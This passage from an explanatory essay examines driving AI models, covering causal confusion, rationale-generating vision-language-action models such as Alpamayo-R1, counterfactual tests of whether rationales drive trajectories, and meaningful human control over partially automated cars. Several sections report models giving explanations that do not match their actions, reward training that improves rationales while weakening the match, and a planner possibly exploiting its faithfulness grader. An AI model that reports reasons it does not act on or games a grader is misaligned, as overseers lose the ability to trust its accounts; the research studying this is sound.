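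They also drew on an experiment by other researchers in a realistic video game, which compared a network that received a record of the car's recent path with one that did not. The network with the record predicted drivers' choices better on recordings it had not seen, but when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common form of this failure the copycat problem, in which the network learns to repeat the previous action.

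The cyclist case can easily produce copycats. Suppose a driver follows the cyclist for 30 seconds and then pulls out, and the recording contains ten moments per second. She carries on as before in 299 of the 300 moments and changes course in one. A network that always predicts "carry on" would be right more than 99% of the time but would never pass a cyclist.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, then found which set gave the right behaviour. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where versions of the network disagreed, or let the versions drive and compared the results. This amounts to changing one fact at a time during training. It is hard to scale because twenty possible cues already form more than a million sets.

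*GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem and uses records of where people look to guide a network's attention. A record that a driver looked down the opposite lane before passing would help a network learn that the lane matters, but it wouldn't show whether she was checking for lorries or for the end of the solid line.

Recent driving models do poorly when researchers ask them directly what matters in a scene. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models on real street scenes. They sorted visible things into those that currently affect the car, those that could within half a second, and those that do neither. When a car approaches a green light, for example, the light affects it, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing could, and a vehicle parked on the shoulder does not.

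The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the thirteen models did worse than chance, which was roughly 46% because most questions had only two possible answers. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models that shared their language components, which suggests that training them to drive made them worse at these questions. A language model drafted the scene descriptions, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them, so some of the remaining answers may be debatable.

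### A model that explains before it drives

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA presented one of the best-documented examples in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, and added short rationales to 700,000 video segments. Each rationale links a decision to its causes, as in "slow down because the cyclist ahead is moving slowly". The labelling works roughly as follows:

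1. Find the moment about half a second before the driver changes what she is doing.
2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, list what could have influenced her.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose what she did from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering.
4. Write a sentence that explains the decision using only the listed influences.

NVIDIA wanted people to label or check about a tenth of the data, and used models such as GPT-5 to label the rest. In step 2, annotators look only at the past, so they can't explain a decision by something the driver could not yet have seen. But they are still onlookers, so the model learns to give explanations that onlookers find plausible.

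The procedure also leaves out most of the commuter's case for passing. She has been stuck for half a minute, but the rationale and the model's input cover only the last two seconds, so neither can reflect how long she has waited. In the reported experiments, the model used only two front-facing cameras, which could not show a queue behind her. Human annotators also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which would presumably remove drivers who crossed a double yellow line. The labelled examples therefore contain far more reasons to stay behind a cyclist than to pass one.

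The fixed list of decisions includes briefly crossing a lane line to get around a hazard. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) found no rationales for this decision among the 150 they collected from the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, and concluded that the model rarely or never produces them.

NVIDIA connects the rationale to the trajectory in two ways. The first is to generate the rationale before the trajectory. The network processes the images and the car's recent motion and generates the rationale, and then a separate module computes the trajectory from the network's internal state. The rationale can therefore influence the trajectory, but so can the images and the motion, and this order doesn't force the module to use the rationale.

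The second is reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Software translates each trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the rationale. The model earns a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Another AI model provides a second reward by grading the rationale from 0 to 5 against a reference. A third reward favours safe and smooth trajectories. NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

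| Training | Rationale grade | Rationale matches trajectory | Average trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the rationale | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for the rationale and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the rationale alone improved the explanations but made them match the driving less well, so anyone judging the model only by its explanations would have thought it had improved. Adding the matching reward raised the match to 0.85, but training had rewarded the model for this same measure. A match also does not show that the trajectory follows the text, because the text may describe a trajectory that the network would have produced anyway.

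Generating rationales improved the driving. On challenging cases, the model's predictions were about 12% closer to the real path than those of a model trained without rationales. It left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for the other model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The model also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention. It took 99 milliseconds to respond, including 70 to produce the rationale. But better driving is weak evidence that the trajectory follows the stated reasons, because training on rationales may simply have taught the network to detect relevant objects.

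### Giving a model thirteen human reasons

*CARE-Drive*, a study from Delft, instead tested whether giving a model human reasons changed its decision. It used three general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, none of which was built for driving. Each received a simulated picture of the road with the cyclist and the double solid line, along with facts in text, such as the cyclist's speed (13 km/h) and how long the car had been following (24 seconds). It then had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

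The prompt contained either the task alone or the task and a policy that set out the thirteen categories of reasons from the Delft interviews. The policy always put avoiding physical harm first and specified how to weigh the remaining reasons, such as legality, efficiency and comfort, when they conflicted. The researchers also either gave the model no instructions on how to reason, told it to reason step by step, or told it to compare the benefits and risks of the two options. They ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the model chose to overtake when the opposite lane was empty.

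| Model | Without the reasons | With the reasons | With the reasons, step by step | With the reasons, comparing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 15 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

No model overtook when it wasn't given the reasons, regardless of how it had to reason. GPT-4.1 overtook in every run when it had both the reasons and instructions on how to reason. The researchers count overtaking as the right answer because, they say, a clear majority of the specialists recommended it, but it was a majority only of those who volunteered an opinion.

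The policy may also have worked by permitting the model to break the law. A model that treats traffic law as binding will stay behind the cyclist. A policy that lists legality as one consideration among several implies that the law can be outweighed, and that alone might be enough to change the model's answer. The researchers always supplied all thirteen reasons together, so the results do not show which ones mattered. Supplying the reasons one at a time, or making the law absolute and keeping the other twelve, would help separate the effect of permission from the model's sensitivity to the reasons.

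#### Changing the scene

The researchers then changed the scene for GPT-4.1, always supplying the reasons. They also let the model explain itself either at any length or in only a few sentences. These are the results when the model compared the two options.

| Scene | Overtakes, unlimited explanation | Overtakes, few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty opposite lane | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
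| Empty opposite lane, car waiting behind | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

With unlimited explanations, the model overtook more often when a car was coming than when the lane was empty. An oncoming car is never a reason to pull out, even though there may have been enough time to pass with 8.5 seconds to spare. The researchers describe the 28 out of 30 as strong alignment with expert judgement, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty lane. With short explanations, the model responded to the oncoming car as a driver might, but it almost stopped overtaking when someone was waiting behind, which most drivers would treat as a reason to pass.

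A larger experiment kept the oncoming car and varied its distance in time from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. It also varied whether a car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following (12, 18 or 24 seconds) and the length of explanation. That gives 120 combinations and, at 30 runs each, 3,600 decisions. The researchers summarised them with a logistic regression, an equation that estimates how each factor changes the odds of overtaking:

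log-odds of overtaking = −1.953 + 3.015 *T* + 1.330 *B* − 0.872 *U* − 0.049 *F* − 4.184 *L*

*T* is the time to collision and *F* is the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *B* is 1 if there is a car behind, *U* is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and *L* is 1 if the explanation must be short. With all five variables at 0 as the baseline, the equation predicts the following.

| Single change from the baseline | Predicted chance of overtaking |
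|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the safety gap and to the car behind in the direction a driver would. The equation is only a rough summary of its behavior. It gives a 12.4% chance of overtaking with 1.7 seconds to spare, but the model almost never overtook in that case.

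The model responded oddly to the other two human considerations. Following the cyclist for longer made no significant difference, although several specialists had counted it as a reason not to stay behind. A passenger in a hurry made the model less likely to overtake, which agrees with neither impatient drivers nor the specialists. Ignoring the hurry would have agreed with most of the specialists, who ranked the passenger's wishes last. The model may have associated hurry with recklessness.

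The length allowed for the explanation had the largest effect on whether the model overtook, though it should not affect that decision. With a distant oncoming car and another car behind, the equation predicts that the model will overtake 92% of the time if it can write freely and 14% of the time if it has to be brief.

Explanation length also affects whether the system could respond fast enough to drive. Unlimited answers took 17 to 20 seconds on average, so an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the model finished. Short answers took about four to six seconds. For a final check, the researchers connected GPT-4.1 to a driving simulator and used short answers to save time. The simulated car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. Both choices were sensible, but the model had hardly responded to the size of the gap when it gave short answers,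 the setting that was fast enough for the simulator.

*CARE-Drive* says in its abstract that the framework assesses whether human reasons causally influence decisions, but in its discussion it claims only systematic associations. The experiment shows more than an association, because the researchers changed only the prompt and the added text changed the decisions. It remains unclear whether the model weighed the reasons in that text. The researchers tested one scenario and left out newer models because of cost and access.

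### Does the rationale cause the action?

*CARE-Drive* tested reasons that people supplied. When a driving model generates its own rationale, that rationale may not have influenced its decision. Suppose a car stays behind the cyclist and its model produces the text "keep distance because the centre line is solid". The text may have helped to determine the trajectory, or the network may have derived both from the images, with neither affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some models are built the second way, so the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. In those models, the text is an explanation of the choice and not its decision rationale.

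In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in which the model's written rationale could influence the trajectory. They kept the images the same, edited the rationale, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" or by deleting the text, and let the model compute a new trajectory. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also paraphrased each rationale and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

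In a separate test, they used the models' unedited output to check whether a car ended up on the left or right when its rationale mentioned going that way. The table shows the three models they tested on the same set of recorded drives.

| Model | Shift when text is deleted | Shift when the decision is rewritten | Shift when cameras are blanked | Ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
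| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always agreed with its text, but changing the text's meaning moved them less than removing the text did. We would expect this if the text and the trajectory came from the same source and the text did not guide the driving. Checking only for agreement would have made AutoVLA seem the most trustworthy of the three models. Rewriting the decision had no effect on the fourth model, ORION, which was tested on a different set of scenes.

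Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its trajectories responded to the meaning of the text but ended on the stated side less than half the time. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, and Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. That may be why Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three kinds of change in meaning that they tried, while Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one.

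Both sets of figures probably make Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues call its response weak because it was at most about a fifth of the response to blanked cameras. But changing a nudge left to a nudge right should move a car only a metre or so, while blanking its cameras should move it much further. The direction test also appears to use the sideways position of the trajectory's end point without allowing for the shape of the road. A car that nudges right on a road curving left will still end up to the left of its original heading.

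Yu and colleagues took the road into account by first checking whether each of their 150 rationales was reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe and logical. They found that 50 were not. Of those 50, 43 contained something the images did not support, such as a vehicle described as ahead that was actually in the next lane. Rationales about lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable rationales. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

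A rationale can be useful as a warning even if it does not cause the action. Seven of the 26 trajectories that contradicted a reliable rationale were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares each trajectory with the lane and flags contradictions with the rationale while the car drives. It caught most of the unsafe cases but also gave many false alarms. It would not flag a car that stayed behind the cyclist for a bad reason, because the text describes staying behind.

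Yu and colleagues summarise two other tests. *VLADriveBench* intervened on rationales in a simulator and found that they shaped the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION, which broadly agrees with Manalu and colleagues. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its trajectories changed 5.3 times as much when the rationale changed too. This is weaker evidence that the rationale shapes the trajectory, because a disturbance big enough to change the text would probably change the trajectory directly.

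Most of these text-editing tests change the stated decision. They can show that a car turns left because its text contains "left", but not that the words after "because" affect the car's behavior. In the cyclist case, an engineer could change "stay behind because the line is solid" to "stay behind because a lorry is coming", and a model that responded only to "stay behind" would produce the same trajectory. To test the stated reason, the engineer has to change the scene.

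Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object named in the rationale from the camera images. The new rationales consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is encouraging, but the new trajectories did not always match them. Researchers could likewise erase the solid line from the images recorded by the car waiting behind the cyclist. If the car still stayed behind and its rationale cited the cyclist's safety, the line was not the only reason for waiting, and perhaps not a reason at all.

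Some researchers try to train models to produce faithful rationales. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 scenarios, with a reward that gave equal weight to an accurate trajectory, the correct format and a faithfulness score from a second, trained model. The second model's ability to recognise faithfulness limits how faithful the planner can become, and the planner may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

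### What preferences can teach

Another way to train a driving model is to show people pairs of trajectories and ask which they prefer. Software fits a reward, *R*, that gives the preferred trajectory the higher score, usually by assuming that

probability of preferring A to B = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the driving model to earn more of this reward. The model can thereby learn preferences that people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as how early to brake behind a cyclist or how much room feels comfortable. For example, a passenger can prefer a pass that leaves a gap of 2.5 metres without knowing that she likes that distance.

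But the reward can match people's choices for the wrong reason. In the worked example of reason scores, the car can pass the cyclist close or wide, and each extra metre of room requires an extra metre over the line. If people always prefer the wide pass, a reward for giving the cyclist room explains every choice, and so does a reward for driving on the wrong side of the road. Ten thousand more comparisons on the same road would not distinguish the two rewards. On a road with a lane wide enough to leave 2.5 metres without crossing the line, the first reward would keep the car in its lane and the second would send it over the line.

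The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which this kind of confusion occurred in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. The tasks did not involve driving, but the problem comes from the method, and many features of driving vary together.

A reward, like a tuned rulebook, reflects its judges' priorities, so one fitted only to passengers' preferences could favour the quicker pass. If judges compare written rationales instead of trajectories, the model learns to write rationales they like, which may not change how it drives. The Alpamayo-R1 experiment that rewarded only the rationale came close to this.

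A developer who wants a car to give cyclists room for the cyclists' sake would therefore have to include comparisons on wide lanes and unmarked roads, where the car can give room without crossing a line, and ask some people who cycle to judge them.

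## Judging whether people keep meaningful human control

Suppose tests show that a car gives cyclists room for the cyclists' sake, waits when a lorry is coming, and crosses a solid line only where a careful driver with the same view would. The car's reasons then match a good driver's, but someone could still doubt that any person controls it. Meaningful human control requires tracing as well as tracking, so at least one person must also understand the car and be rightly answerable for it.

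### Whether alignment amounts to control

The case for treating alignment as a form of control is short:

1. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons.
2. In everyday driving, drivers' reasons are relevant.
3. A car aligned with drivers' reasons responds to them.
4. So the car meets the tracking condition, at least as far as drivers' reasons go.

Premise 3 is true only if alignment means more than doing what drivers do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts every job that pays more. Her choices track money, even if the best-paid jobs also happen to be the most interesting. Similarly, a car that waits at every solid line is not under its driver's control, even if she would have waited at this one, because it would still wait if she had a good reason to pass.

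A car can also respond to the right facts without responding to the person in it. A network trained on thousands of careful drivers might react to lorries, bends and nervous cyclists exactly as those drivers do, whatever the commuter thought. Veluwenkamp considers this enough for tracking, because a good reason counts no matter who has it. But someone who thinks the car should track the commuter's own plans would want its behaviour to change when her plans do.

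A car that tracks perfectly may still fail on tracing. Suppose the engineers who trained this network know its average error but have never examined when it crosses solid lines, and the owner believes that it never does. The car crosses them to pass cyclists, for good reasons, but nobody who could answer for this behavior knows about it. Alignment is therefore not sufficient for meaningful human control.

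An automated vehicle doesn't strictly need to share human drivers' reasons for people to keep meaningful control of it. A driverless delivery van might never exceed 25 km/h, never cross a solid line, and pull over whenever three vehicles are waiting behind it. No human drives like this, but lawmakers might want slow vans to. If they later wrote an exception for passing cyclists, the operator's engineers would change the software. The van would follow lawmakers' reasons, and the engineers, who understand the van, would accept responsibility for it.

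A level 2 car can also be under control without sharing its driver's reasons, because the driver is part of the system. If the car waits behind a cyclist, an attentive driver can steer around when she judges that she should, so she and the car together respond to her reasons even though the car alone does not.

The van's passengers and the drivers queuing behind it may also have relevant reasons. If so, a van that ignored those reasons would fail the tracking condition, and some alignment with road users would be necessary. The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons are relevant.

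### Four properties of a system under control

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, collected ideas for meeting the two conditions and grouped them into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and its software stays within it.
2. People and software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its surroundings.
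3. The relevant people and software have the ability and authority to control the system, so that people can act on their responsibility.
4. The software's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An operational design domain covers what a car can do, and a moral operational design domain adds what it ought to do. A level 2 car with good sensors may be able to cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist, so its developer should state whether it ought to, and for whose sake. The relevant reasons may include safety, shorter journeys and more independence for older people, and they can conflict. Engineers can enforce physical limits with geofencing, which confines a function to mapped areas. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral limits to stay blurred because people disagree about them, and want people to decide when the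 system should depart from those limits.

The driver and the car most need compatible representations of the situation when control passes between them. If the driver thinks the car is in charge and the car's software treats her as in charge, nobody is driving. Behind the cyclist, the commuter may believe that the car is about to pass when it plans to keep following. A car could check that its driver has understood by starting a manoeuvre gently and waiting for her reaction before committing to it. Designers also have to decide how much the car should represent about other people, such as whether it needs a pedestrian's age and intentions as well as their position and path.

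For ability and authority, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between people and machines:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The driver of a level 2 car has full authority, since she can steer or brake at any time, and she is usually fully responsible by law. But she is less able to control the car when her attention drifts or when the car warns her only at the last second. Designers can reduce this mismatch by keeping her attentive or giving her more time to react, or lawmakers can hold her responsible for less.

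The links to responsible people should run in both directions. The forward link requires an engineer who sets the penalty for crossing a line to know at the time that they are responsible for what follows. The backward link requires that an investigator can start from a dangerously close pass and find the decisions that led to it, so developers have to record those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. It is especially demanding for a learned network, where the decision that led to a close pass may have been to include certain recordings among the millions used for training.

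A developer could align a car's reasons with those of drivers without achieving the last two properties. For example, the car might pass cyclists flawlessly even though its driver has no practical way to stop it and the developer has no record of why it passes them.

### What Tesla drivers reported

The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both level 2 systems. Sina Nordhoff and colleagues had collected the interviews for other research, including a study of why drivers switch the systems off. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 99 of them, leaving out four in German, to judge whether the systems met the tracking and tracing conditions in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. The interviews, held by video call, lasted 78 minutes on average. Nordhoff and colleagues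 had recruited the participants largely through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their safety scores, so the participants were probably keener on the technology than most drivers, and perhaps more careful.

To assess tracking, the researchers considered only the safety expectations that the driver and the manufacturer had for the car's safety features. They used software to find transcript passages about emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping by searching for pairs of related words close together. They then checked whether the feature in each passage had worked as Tesla describes it, which represented the manufacturer's expectation, and whether the driver expressed a sense of safety or trust, which represented the driver's.

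| What a driver described | Manufacturer's expectation | Driver's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for something the driver had not seen | Met | Met |
| A warning and hard braking for a car turning off about 200 metres ahead | Met | Not met |
| Lane keeping that passes too close to parked vehicles | Met | Not met |
| Braking when there is no obstacle | Not met | Not met |
| Sunlight blinding a camera that monitors the blind spot | Not met | Not met |

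Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both the driver's expectations and Tesla's description in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a much more mixed record. No passage included a feature that fell short of Tesla's description but still satisfied the driver.

The clearest disparity involves the parked vehicles. The car stayed in its lane, as its makers intended, but a driver would have treated the parked vehicles as a reason to move over.

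An earlier analysis of the same interviews casts doubt on using drivers' feelings as a measure of tracking. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) judged separately whether the car did what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it when accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Their counts for the four tasks add up to these totals.

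| How the driver felt | Driver's reasons tracked | Driver's reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

In 13 of the 54 instances in which drivers felt safe, the car had not done what they wanted. Some felt safe because they could easily brake or accelerate, and others because they thought the car drove better than they did. The 2025 analysis would presumably have recorded their expectations as met. The zero in the table may also be partly due to the method, because the researchers used the same passage to judge whether a driver felt safe and whether the car did what the driver wanted. A driver who calls a lane change frightening is unlikely to be describing one that went as she wanted.

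Some of the judgements about reasons are also debatable. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, since the driver had not expected the move. But if the driver's reason for changing lanes was to get ahead, the car served it better than the driver would have.

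To assess tracing, the 2025 analysis treated the driver as the person responsible for the car, because Tesla's instructions say so. The researchers then checked whether drivers knew they should stay alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to take over, and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping one there. Sixteen said that what they did with their hands depended on the system, 26 said the same about their alertness, and 28 about their readiness to intervene. They tended to be vigilant with Full Self-Driving Beta and more relaxed with Autopilot, especially on motorways. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to prevent warnings, or jiggled the wheel when the car prompted them.

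Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted responsibility. One expected to "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot. The analysis reports no drivers who rejected responsibility, but it included only themes that at least five drivers had mentioned, so it would have left out this view if fewer than five had expressed it.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. Their evidence on tracking supports this conclusion for safety, but their evidence on tracing is harder to interpret. A driver who always keeps both hands on the wheel would do well on their criteria even if they had no idea whether the car will ever cross a solid line. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, who may be a designer, so drivers' lapses don't show that the requirement is unmet. The researchers could not have found such a designer, because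 they had accepted Tesla's view that the driver is responsible.

The drivers' accounts point to a problem for alignment at level 2. The more confident drivers were in the system, the less ready they were to intervene. If a developer makes the car behave more like drivers would, drivers will have fewer reasons to take over and will probably pay less attention. Better tracking could then leave them less able to fulfil their legal responsibility. Suryana and colleagues suggest stricter prompts to hold the wheel on motorways, where the system seems reliable, and perhaps fewer in cities, where drivers are already alert.

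### Sharing the steering and trading it

Designers can also keep drivers involved through the steering wheel. With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel where the automation is steering and push against it. With traded control, only one of them steers at a time. In the version of traded control Delft researchers tested in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a push on the wheel switched the automation off. It gradually took over again once the driver had relaxed her grip for more than a second.

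The participants were 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at Delft. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove along a simulated two-way road about 1.4 km long. The car had no brake or accelerator and kept to 50 km/h. Other vehicles kept to 40, so participants had to move into the opposite lane to overtake nine of them, while five others approached in that lane. After one drive without automation, each participant completed four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. On every automated drive, the car steered into the path of a motorcycle without warning.

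After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with records of the participants' steering.

With shared control, participants reacted faster to the failure, used less peak force, kept a longer time to collision and intervened more often than with traded control. The researchers had predicted these differences and four others, including smoother driving and less opposition between driver and automation, but found no evidence for those four. Part of the advantage may come from how they defined the measures. A reaction began when the driver's force first opposed the automation's under shared control, but when the driver took authority from the automation under traded control.

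The ratings were harder to explain. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between what participants did and how they felt, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Participants who reacted later reported more control, a statistically significant result but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 15 tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

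Participants rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. They felt about equally responsible in both modes. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. Suryana, whose thesis includes a version of the experiment, concludes more firmly that shared control better supports meaningful human control. The more cautious reading is more appropriate because the participants were a small group of similar people and tried only two simple systems.

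The car followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to its driver, so participants who felt understood did so because the path happened to match their intentions. The researchers infer that careful tuning may be enough to create a feeling of mutual understanding. Such tuning is useful for making a car pleasant to drive, but a manufacturer could also use it to make drivers feel in control without giving them more control. The researchers warn that feeling in control doesn't prove that the conditions for control are met.

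Because the car's speed was fixed, every participant had to overtake. They could disagree with the car about how to pass, but not about whether to pass, which is the point of disagreement in the cyclist case. Still, the experiment suggests how the commuter could express her reasons at level 2. With shared control, she could steer gently towards the opposite lane, feel the car resist at the solid line, and steer across it despite the resistance if she judged that the road was clear.

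### What recorded behaviour leaves out

Suryana concludes from this work that records of behaviour can show aspects of tracking in particular events, but that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer tracing. When the driver and the automation push the wheel in opposite directions, the record shows a conflict at that moment. It doesn't show whether the driver, or anyone at the manufacturer, knew that the car could fail to detect a motorcycle. Two drivers may grab the wheel equally fast, one because she understands the system's weaknesses and the other because she is startled.

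Records are also ambiguous about tracking. The driver and the automation will hardly oppose each other if the car takes the path she wants, but the same is true if she has stopped paying attention. An analyst would need other evidence, such as where she was looking, to tell these cases apart.

Assessing tracing takes other kinds of evidence, such as design records, training materials and interviews with drivers and engineers. Interviews can show whether a driver feels responsible, but whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on what she knew and could have done.

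One of the propositions Suryana offers for debate alongside the thesis is that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, drivers will stop feeling responsible when a car drives so well that nothing seems dangerous. The simulator experiment can't settle this. Participants felt responsible in both modes, but the researchers had told them to expect failures, and every automated drive contained one.

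### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap created by machines that learn. Their makers can't fully predict their behaviour and their users can't fully control it, so it may be unfair to blame either for the harm the machines cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later argued that there are several gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain to the victims or the public what happened, or nobody who felt responsible for preventing the harm.

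All of these could follow if the commuter's level 2 car crossed the line by itself and hit the motorcyclist in the dip. She didn't choose to pass, the engineers can't explain why the car did, and she and the engineers had each assumed the other was watching for this danger.

In practice, people usually do find someone to blame, often the driver. Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which people held drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately responsible for collisions, even when the system's limitations had left them little chance to respond. They also cite research in which 78% of drivers were unable to override unnecessary braking. Such blame conflicts with the rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. If a car gives its driver one second's warning and she needs several, whoever decided that one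 second was enough is largely responsible for the failure to avoid the crash.

Making the car's reasons more like a driver's may prevent some of the crashes that raise questions of responsibility, but it does not close these gaps in responsibility. When a network has learned to pass cyclists from thousands of drivers, an engineer can say that it only does what people do, but none of those people decided that this car should pass this cyclist. A developer closes the gap by deciding which drivers the network should copy and when it may cross a lane line, and by having someone accept responsibility for those decisions.

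### Whether the concept is too broad to test

Critics say meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the circumstances in which systems operate, and gives designers no concrete guidance. Its conditions can also seem too easy to meet. Suryana and colleagues (2024) write that any automated driving system satisfies the tracking condition to some extent. A car that waits behind the cyclist tracks the lawmaker's reasons, and one that passes tracks the commuter's. If tracking either person's reasons is enough, no behaviour could fail the condition.

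The Delft researchers have tried to answer the critics by making the concept of meaningful human control more specific. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived the four properties from the two conditions, and the simulator researchers turned three of the properties into statements for drivers to rate. They left out the fourth, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes. Other researchers can now repeat and criticise this work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also deny that staying within a moral domain is a pass-or-fail matter, and Suryana agrees that control comes in degrees. Another of his propositions is that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control, and he regards the concept as a principle to guide design.

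Treating control as a matter of degree is sensible, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a principle can guide design and still be too vague for anyone to tell whether a design has followed it. Most of the simulator researchers' predictions about ratings failed, and they concluded that future studies should use larger samples and better measures. That is reasonable after one small experiment, but if researchers always blame the measures, no result will count against their account of control.

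A claim that people keep meaningful human control is easier to test when it is specific. Before a test, a developer could state whose reasons the car should track, which facts should change its behaviour, and who will answer for it. For example, the developer might claim that a car tracks the lawmaker's concern for safety at solid lines, that it will wait wherever it can't see 120 metres of clear road, and that a named engineer is responsible for that distance. Testers could refute the first two claims by placing the car on a bend where the line has worn away. They could check the third by asking the engineer what the car does there. People could still disagree about whether the car should track the lawmaker's reasons, but that is a moral question that no test of the car would resolve.

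### When there is no driver

Nearly all this evidence comes from drivers at level 2, who can correct the car and are legally responsible. A level 4 car may carry only passengers. If it has no steering wheel or pedals, they have neither the ability nor the authority to control a manoeuvre, so by the rule above they are not responsible for it.

Tracking then depends much more on the car itself. When the car misses a reason at level 2, the driver can act on it, for example by steering round the cyclist, but at level 4 nobody acts on it until someone changes the software or the road, or intervenes remotely. Alignment is still not strictly necessary, as the slow delivery van shows, but it matters more because nobody on board can compensate when it is missing. The drivers' reasons in question are now those of an imagined careful driver, whom the developer and the regulator have to describe.

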